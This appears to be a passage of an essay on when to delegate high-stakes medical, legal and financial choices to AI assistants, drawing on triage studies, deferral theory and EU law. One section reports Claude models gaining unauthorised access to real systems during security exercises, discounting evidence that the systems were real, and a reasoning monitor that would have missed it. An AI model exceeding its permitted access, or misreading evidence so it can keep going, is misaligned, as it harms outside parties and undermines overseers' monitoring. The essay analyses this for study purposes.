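These models were from 2024, and newer ones should know more medicine, but it is less certain that their users would do better. High scores on medical exam questions did not predict which scenarios people would handle well. Conversations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o did not predict this either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time.

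The trial also shows a flaw in the "AI alone" arm of most medical studies, where the model gets a case written by a doctor who has included the relevant facts. If the woman with the blood test delegates her decision, the model will get only what she thinks to type.

### Letting the model ask

A model could make up for an incomplete description by interviewing the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of an assistant. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with little more than an instruction to stick to health, so the user led the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

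The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the person later reported getting from a clinician. The interviewing versions were accurate 72% to 78% of the time, on average 28% higher than the user-led version. Accuracy differed little between questions taken from a standard medical interview and questions the model chose.

For 517 of the conversations, clinicians read the transcript and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The assistant's lists had about 2.6 times the odds of including the reported diagnosis. The clinicians couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so the result doesn't show how the assistant compares with a doctor's appointment. It does suggest that a fairly old model was better than clinicians at thinking of possible diagnoses when both had the same facts.

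This is good evidence that incomplete information is a fixable part of the problem, but the study didn't test what people would do with the list. A user given five possible diagnoses still has to choose between them, and Bean and colleagues' participants lost the most at that step.

### How often the advice is too relaxed

Under-triage, or recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, is the dangerous error for someone deciding whether to wait. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 replies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

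That figure comes from four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, the assistant under-triaged none. In the asthma case, it noted in its explanation that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, a sign of failing breathing, but treated the finding as inconclusive.

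Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same four emergencies through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
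| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text reply that counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor soon, typically the same day. For the diabetic patient without test results, the usual advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high or couldn't be checked. The scoring counted this as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician reviewed a sample of 23 replies and rated 20 as safe.

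Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that the 52% figure is not a stable property of these models, but their results are less reassuring for users, who mostly get free-text answers. A conditional plan is safe for a reader who carries out every step, and the British trial gives little reason to assume that people will. A single-letter answer is harder to misread, but it leaves no room to ask a question.

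Somewhat newer models have also been tested on breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 replies to high-risk scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With so few replies, ChatGPT-5.5's measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 2% and 19%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier tools, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17%.

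An 8% miss rate doesn't mean that 8% of people told to wait are in danger. That depends on how many of those who ask have an emergency. Take 10,000 people, and assume that the assistant misses 8% of emergencies and correctly tells 90% of the others that they can wait:

| Emergencies among those who ask | Wrongly told to wait | Rightly told to wait | "You can wait" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 16 | 8,820 | 99.8% |
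| 1 in 5 | 160 | 7,200 | 97.8% |

In the first row, acting on the advice makes sense as long as a missed emergency is less than about 550 times as bad as an unnecessary call. In the second row, the limit is 45 times. The same assistant can therefore be reliable enough for worried people with mild symptoms but not for people who already have an abnormal test result. The woman with raised potassium belongs to a riskier group than the average person who asks about their health, and she can't learn how much riskier from a published miss rate.

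### Invented cases in court

The best-known failure in law is a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had replied that it was. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over the brief.

The model gave a wrong answer with unfounded confidence, and the lawyers failed to check it. Asking the same chatbot in the same conversation is a poor check because models are biased towards their own answers. Looking the decision up in a legal database would have settled the question in minutes. A check that quick is worth making when a mistake would be so serious, even if the assistant is right 99% of the time.

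After confirming that a court decision exists, a lawyer still has to read it to establish whether it supports the argument. Reading it takes longer than confirming that it exists, and removes some of the reason for using the assistant.

A court case can show how a failure happens, but not how often. This case also involved a chatbot from 2023, which is now many generations old. Invented court decisions are probably the easiest errors for opponents and judges to find, since anyone can search for them. If an assistant misjudges the chance of winning or calculates a deadline under the wrong rule, the mistake may never be traced to it. Deciding whether lawyers should delegate such questions would require a study that gives the same files to lawyers alone, a current assistant alone, and lawyers using that assistant, then has experts grade the results without knowing who produced them.

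### Advice about money

Most news about chatbots and money concerns the assistant alone. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported in September that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. *ИИ не прошел проверку на финансовую грамотность* (2026), in the Russian trade outlet Sostav.ru, reported a 99% error rate on complex calculations. If both figures come from the same research, the average depends heavily on how many calculations the test included, and people should expect much better answers when they ask what a pension is than when they ask how much theirs will pay.

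That fits what experts told NPR, which is that AI can get the fundamentals of personal finance right but may struggle with nuanced questions (Bisaha, 2026, *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*). Nuanced questions often depend on facts about the user, such as debts, tax status or when they will need the money, so some of these failures may come from missing information, as they did in medicine.

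Researchers at the University of Georgia also found that the advice was inconsistent, according to *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026). If two assistants give different figures for the same tax bill, at least one is wrong, and a person who asks both will know to check. Matching figures are less conclusive, because models can make the same mistake.

A widely quoted figure about actual losses deserves little weight. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, a platform for professional services, commissioned the survey and stands to gain if people distrust chatbots. The figure also leaves out anyone who made or saved money. A loss doesn't prove the advice was bad, since a sensible investment can fall in value.

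Even a reliable error rate of 57% would not be enough to decide whether to ask a chatbot. The chatbot is an improvement if people answering by themselves get 70% of the same questions wrong, but a poor substitute for a human adviser who gets 10% wrong. It may still be the better choice when a question is too small to justify the adviser's fee. And if people can tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong, they might do better with it than either would alone, as happened with the birds. These reports blame the models' answers, but an error rate for the models alone can't show whether the answers sounded too sure or whether people would have followed them.

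## When handing a high-stakes choice to an assistant is justified

If an assistant makes better decisions alone than the people who would otherwise decide, that is a good reason to let it decide. When the stakes are high, though, a good average record isn't enough, because the record may come from cases unlike the current one, and a mistake may be discovered too late to correct.

### When advice becomes delegation

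When a person treats an assistant's answer as advice, they weigh it against other things and may decide otherwise. When they delegate the choice, the assistant's answer settles it. In selective delegation, the assistant settles only the cases where it is confident enough, and a person decides the rest.

In practice it can be hard to tell advice from delegation. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her blood test result needs urgent attention. She makes the final decision, but if she would go to bed after reading "it can wait" and to hospital after reading "go now", and has no view of her own to weigh against either answer, she has delegated the choice.

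In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered when supplying a credit score amounts to making a decision. A woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, but the German court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get a proper explanation from anyone, because the agency wouldn't owe her one and the lender generally wouldn't have the information.

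A high rate of agreement doesn't prove delegation. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and a reviewer approves 98% of its answers. The reviewer may be stopping every error, or may be approving nearly everything unread. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that separates these cases by requiring people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An organisation can test this by including cases where it knows the AI's answer is wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. A reviewer who stops hardly any of them is leaving the decisions to the AI.

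### The argument for delegating

The case for handing over a high-stakes choice has five premises:

1. On this kind of case, the assistant makes fewer errors than whoever would otherwise decide, or less costly ones.
2. The evidence for this covers cases like the present one.
3. The assistant pursues the chooser's aims.
4. Someone can notice its errors and undo them.
5. The people affected can accept having the choice made for them in this way.

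Some people think the first two conditions are enough. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients a year, and its doctors misjudge 5% of cases while an AI misjudges 3% of the same cases. Keeping the doctors in charge then means 200 more mistakes a year. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can say in advance which patients will be affected, but a clinic that turned down a drug with the same advantage would be expected to justify its decision. On this view, preferring human judgment means accepting more injured patients unless it improves results, and anyone with that preference should say how many more they would accept.

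This is a powerful argument, and the other three premises have to earn their place against it.

### Mistakes that no test contains

The clinic's figures give the number of mistakes, but some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm. The AI then prevents 200 units of harm a year, or 0.02 per patient. But if the AI also makes catastrophic mistakes that the doctors would not have made, each doing 1,000 units of harm, one such mistake per 50,000 patients would cancel the whole advantage.

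If catastrophes occur in one of every 50,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has a 98% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the clinic would need to see about 150,000 cases without a catastrophe.

The choice between a doctor and a model depends on the difference between their rates of rare disasters. The doctors' rate is also uncertain, because nobody has tested them on 150,000 cases either. But medicine has had a long time to learn how doctors fail, and hospitals have procedures for tiredness, haste and bad handwriting. They have had only a few years to learn how language models fail, and the models keep changing.

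When a catastrophe is conceivable but too rare to measure, a fixed limit is more useful than a better estimate. A clinic could send every potassium result above a certain level to a doctor, whatever the AI concludes. The rule takes some of the doctors' time, but it works without anyone knowing how often the AI would have been wrong. It protects only against disasters that someone has thought of, so being able to undo mistakes also matters.

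### Does the evidence cover this case?

Before it is given a high-stakes choice, an assistant should have been tested on cases that resemble the one at hand in the respects that affect how often it is right. The match can't be exact, because nobody has tested the assistant on this woman, with her kidney function and medications, on this Friday evening. The same is true of every doctor and every drug, so requiring an exact match would rule them out too.

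Some of the relevant factors are known. Who describes the case matters a great deal, as the British trial with members of the public showed. The mix of severe and mild cases, the form of the answer, and the version of the model also matter. The last is a problem because developers replace models faster than researchers can run trials. A hospital can partly get around this by keeping a few thousand of its own past cases with known outcomes and running each new version on them before switching.

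A private user can't do any of this, so the woman can't establish that the published results apply to her.

### Whose aims?

Approval training rewards an assistant for answers that raters like, which only partly match what the person making the choice wants. That person can correct for the difference when the assistant only advises, but loses the chance to do so by delegating the choice.

An assistant without hidden goals can still fail the person relying on it while pursuing exactly the task it was given. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake made this false. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems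 were real, in ways that favoured continuing the task. It also found recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The finding most relevant to delegation comes from the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed the evidence the model had received, piece by piece and without the preceding history, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but read it worse in the middle of a task it was trying to finish. Calibration scores come from isolated questions, so they may not hold for judgments the model makes during a task when one possible answer would require it to stop.

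Checking the model's reasoning wasn't a complete safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and serious recklessness. Later tests showed that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

These incidents provide little direct evidence about an assistant giving medical or financial advice. The models had instructions to carry out attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models also made no attempt to hide what they had done. In simulated replications, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But 30% is still high, and the incidents weaken the second premise as well as the third, because Anthropic's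 tests before release had given no warning of a problem this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Human advisers also misread evidence in favour of what they are already doing. A surgeon who likes to operate may see reasons to operate, so patients ask another surgeon. The experiment with fresh copies suggests that users can do something similar with little effort by putting the same facts to an assistant in a new conversation, with no history and no task to complete. This won't catch errors that the model makes every time.

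### Noticing a mistake in time

Being able to undo a mistake lowers the confidence a person needs before acting. Suppose the harm from an uncorrected mistake is 99 times the benefit of a right answer, but only 4 times the benefit if someone notices the mistake early and reverses it. If nobody catches mistakes in time, the person needs 99% confidence to act. If someone catches half of them, the average harm falls to 51.5 times the benefit and the required confidence to 98%. If someone catches nine in ten, the average harm is 13.5 times the benefit and the required confidence is 93%.

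Most of the benefit comes only when people catch nearly all the mistakes, and catching half is hardly better than catching none. A company that lets an assistant sort invoices will probably learn of missed payments when suppliers complain, but someone who lets an assistant choose between two pensions may not discover a mistake for thirty years.

Many serious choices can't be undone whichever way they go. A patient with a suspected stroke can't take back either the treatment or an hour's delay. In such cases irreversibility is not a reason to prefer a person, and the decision should go to whoever makes the less harmful errors in the time available. Irreversibility is a reason not to delegate when there is an easy way to keep the options open, such as a ten-minute phone call, a second scan or a week's delay before signing. The woman has such an option. If her potassium could become dangerous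 without symptoms, she also can't notice the mistake during the night, so her threshold stays near the top of the range.

### One error, a million users

A doctor's mistake harms that doctor's patients. A mistake in a widely used model can reach everyone who asks the same question.

Suppose a million people ask whether they can take the same two drugs together. If each asks a different doctor, and each doctor has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 20,000 people will get bad advice, almost certainly between 19,500 and 20,500. If they instead all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 2% chance that all million do.

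The expected number of mistakes is 20,000 whether they happen independently or all together, and each person's risk is also the same. The difference matters little to someone choosing only for themselves, except that when mistakes are shared, a second opinion from a friend with the same assistant is worthless. It matters a lot to a health service, which may cope with 20,000 extra emergencies spread across a country but collapse under a million, so the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. The same is true for a bank whose loans all depend on one misjudgment.

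Two things partly offset the risk of shared errors. Assistants don't always give the same answer to nearly identical descriptions, which makes them less reliable but also means they don't all make the same mistakes. A developer who finds a shared error can also correct it for every user at once, whereas retraining every doctor would take much longer. But someone has to find the error first, and if every hospital uses the same model, there is nothing to compare it with. A health service could assign some cases to another model or to people, and investigate where the results differ. This would slightly reduce overall accuracy if the alternative is worse.

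### Someone to answer for the decision

People who want a person in charge can argue for it even if they don't believe that people decide better. They can argue that someone who loses a loan, a job or a place on a treatment list is entitled to hear the reasons and object to them, and to have the decision made by somebody who stands to lose something for deciding carelessly. An assistant cannot lose a professional licence or be made to pay compensation. On this view, a system that makes fewer mistakes may still wrong the people it harms, because there is nobody they can hold accountable.

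Arguably, the person who answers for a decision need not make it case by case. A hospital board that adopts a system, sets its limits and keeps records of what it does can answer for the results, as an airline answers for its autopilot. The board can pay compensation and withdraw the system. This seems right, but it demands a lot of the board, which is accountable in practice only if someone can reconstruct why the system refused a patient and someone has the power to reverse the refusal.

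Human review can be a formality even when a person signs every decision. A reviewer who has half a minute for each file takes the blame for mistakes they could not have found in that time. Review can also make decisions worse, as its critics argue. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer overturns 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors, but also overturns 4% of the 950 right ones, which adds 38. The total rises from 50 to 68. To reduce the total, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 2.1% of the right decisions. If the AI made only 10 errors, the limit would be 0.4%.

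So the better the AI is, the more careful a reviewer has to be to avoid doing damage. This agrees with the meta-analyses, in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. It doesn't show that all review is harmful, since a reviewer who knows things the AI doesn't may easily meet the standard. We can't learn how often professionals do from most experiments, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

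The arithmetic is a reason not to review every decision, but selective review can still reduce errors. Suppose the same reviewer looks only at decisions that the people affected object to, and that they object to 30 of the 50 wrong decisions and 38 of the 950 right ones. The reviewer now corrects 12 errors and introduces one or two, leaving about 40. The objectors may also bring facts that the AI never had, which should improve the reviewer's judgment. Such appeals improve the results and give people someone who must answer to them, provided they learn of the decision, can see that something is wrong, and can object before the harm is done.

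Consent is simpler when people choose for themselves. A woman who understands the risk of a bad choice may let an assistant decide how she spends her evening, but a bank can't accept that risk on an applicant's behalf.

### Dividing the cases

Selective delegation is meant to keep most of the AI's advantage while using people where they add something. The idea predates language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an item. The system should answer when the probability of its most likely answer is above a threshold and reject the item otherwise. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

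If an error costs $E$, handing a case over costs $R$, and the AI's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the AI should answer when

$$(1-p)\,E < R, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}.$$

With an error at 100 and a handover at 5, the AI should keep every case in which it is at least 95% likely to be right. This treats a handover as a fixed cost. A person who takes over a case can also get it wrong, with probability $h$, so the AI should hand over only when

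$$1 - p > h + \frac{R}{E}.$$

If the person errs on 20% of such cases, the cut-off falls from 95% to 75%. An AI that is 80% likely to be right should then keep the case, because the person is no more likely to be right and would have to be paid.

Research on learning to defer builds on this comparison by training a model to hand cases to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes later work that extends this to several experts with different strengths, so the system must also choose whom to ask. A simpler version needs no such training. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant for preparing sales quotes that uses thresholds on the model's calibrated confidence, set to meet a target error rate, with a person as the final stage. This confidence comes from the model's internal probabilities, not from its stated confidence.

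Calibration helps identify which cases an AI should hand to a person. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases, 900 easy and 100 hard. It gets 36 of the easy ones wrong (4%) and 44 of the hard ones (44%). A person would get 20% of the hard ones wrong. With the costs above, the AI should keep the easy cases and hand the hard ones to a person.

| | Cases for the person | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total errors |
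|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 0 | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| AI flags all the hard cases | 100 | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Overconfident AI flags 20 hard cases | 20 | 36 | 39 | 75 |

In the last row, the person gets 4 of the 20 flagged cases wrong, and the AI gets about 35 of the other 80 wrong. The AI's knowledge and the person's skill haven't changed, but the division of labour now prevents about 5 errors instead of 24, and its value after paying for the person's time is 380 instead of 1,900.

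Overconfidence also hides the loss by making the predicted number of errors too low. Chow pointed out that one can calculate the error rate directly from how many cases a system rejects at each cut-off, provided its probabilities are right. If an AI states 96% on the easy cases and 56% on the hard ones, those probabilities predict its 80 errors before anyone has checked an answer. If it instead states 90% on the 80 hard cases it keeps, the prediction for all the cases it keeps is 44 errors, when the true number is about 71.

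Whether this can be repaired depends on discrimination, meaning how well the AI's confidence separates hard cases from easy ones. If the AI gives 90% to those 80 hard cases and 96% to the easy ones, a hospital with enough past outcomes can learn that the AI is right in only 56% of the cases it rates at 90%, and send those to the person. If it gives 96% to both, no cut-off separates them. Recalibration would then correctly lower all 980 to about 93%, which is well above 75%, so the AI would keep them all. Overconfidence may also be worse for some kinds of case than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of answer. Separate cut-offs worked better than a single one on satellite and aerial images.

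Human time is also limited. If the person has time for only 50 of the hard cases, the total is 68 errors even with perfect flags. If an underconfident AI also flagged 300 easy cases, the hard ones would be difficult to find.

Learning from experience is hard because human feedback arrives late and covers only some cases, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* notes of its own setting. If people check only the cases an overconfident AI flags, they will see little evidence of its overconfidence. Checking a random sample of the cases it handles itself can reveal the problem. With 50 checks per thousand cases, people would find about 36 errors after ten thousand cases where the AI's stated confidence implied 22, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Detection takes this many cases even with an error rate of 7%, and it would take far longer if errors were rare.

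### What European law requires

EU law restricts delegation when an organisation makes decisions about other people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent.

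In *OQ v Land Hessen* the CJEU read this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Under all three exceptions, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, put their own view and contest the result. Where a national law authorises the decision, the safeguards must also include appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, the closest the judgment comes to requiring calibration. Automated decisions may use sensitive information, such as health data, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

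Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed altering it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations were still to come. The 2016 text applies for now.

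*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

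None of this is in force yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

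The rule addresses the danger of nominal review, but awareness is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An overseer with 300 files a day may be aware of automation bias and still have no time to resist it. Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have also had mixed results. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. A rule that required organisations to measure whether overseers catch errors would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

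Article 22 has little bearing on the woman with the blood test, because it concerns decisions others make about her. It does not stop her from letting a chatbot decide whether she calls the night line.

### Conditions for delegating

These conditions correspond, in order, to the five premises. When one fails, the assistant's answer should remain advice, or a person should decide the cases where that condition fails.

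1. On the same cases, the assistant's mistakes cost less in total than those of whoever would otherwise decide, including a person using the assistant. Fixed limits send foreseeable catastrophes to a person.
2. The comparison used the current version, descriptions like the ones it will really get and a similar mix of cases, and someone keeps checking a random sample of its decisions.
3. The assistant has been told what the chooser most wants to avoid, and a fresh conversation with the same facts and no task to finish leads to the same answer.
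4. Someone would notice nearly all serious mistakes in time to undo them, or there is no affordable way to keep the options open.
5. A person or organisation with the power to reverse the decision answers for it, and the people affected have agreed to the arrangement or can contest the result before it harms them.
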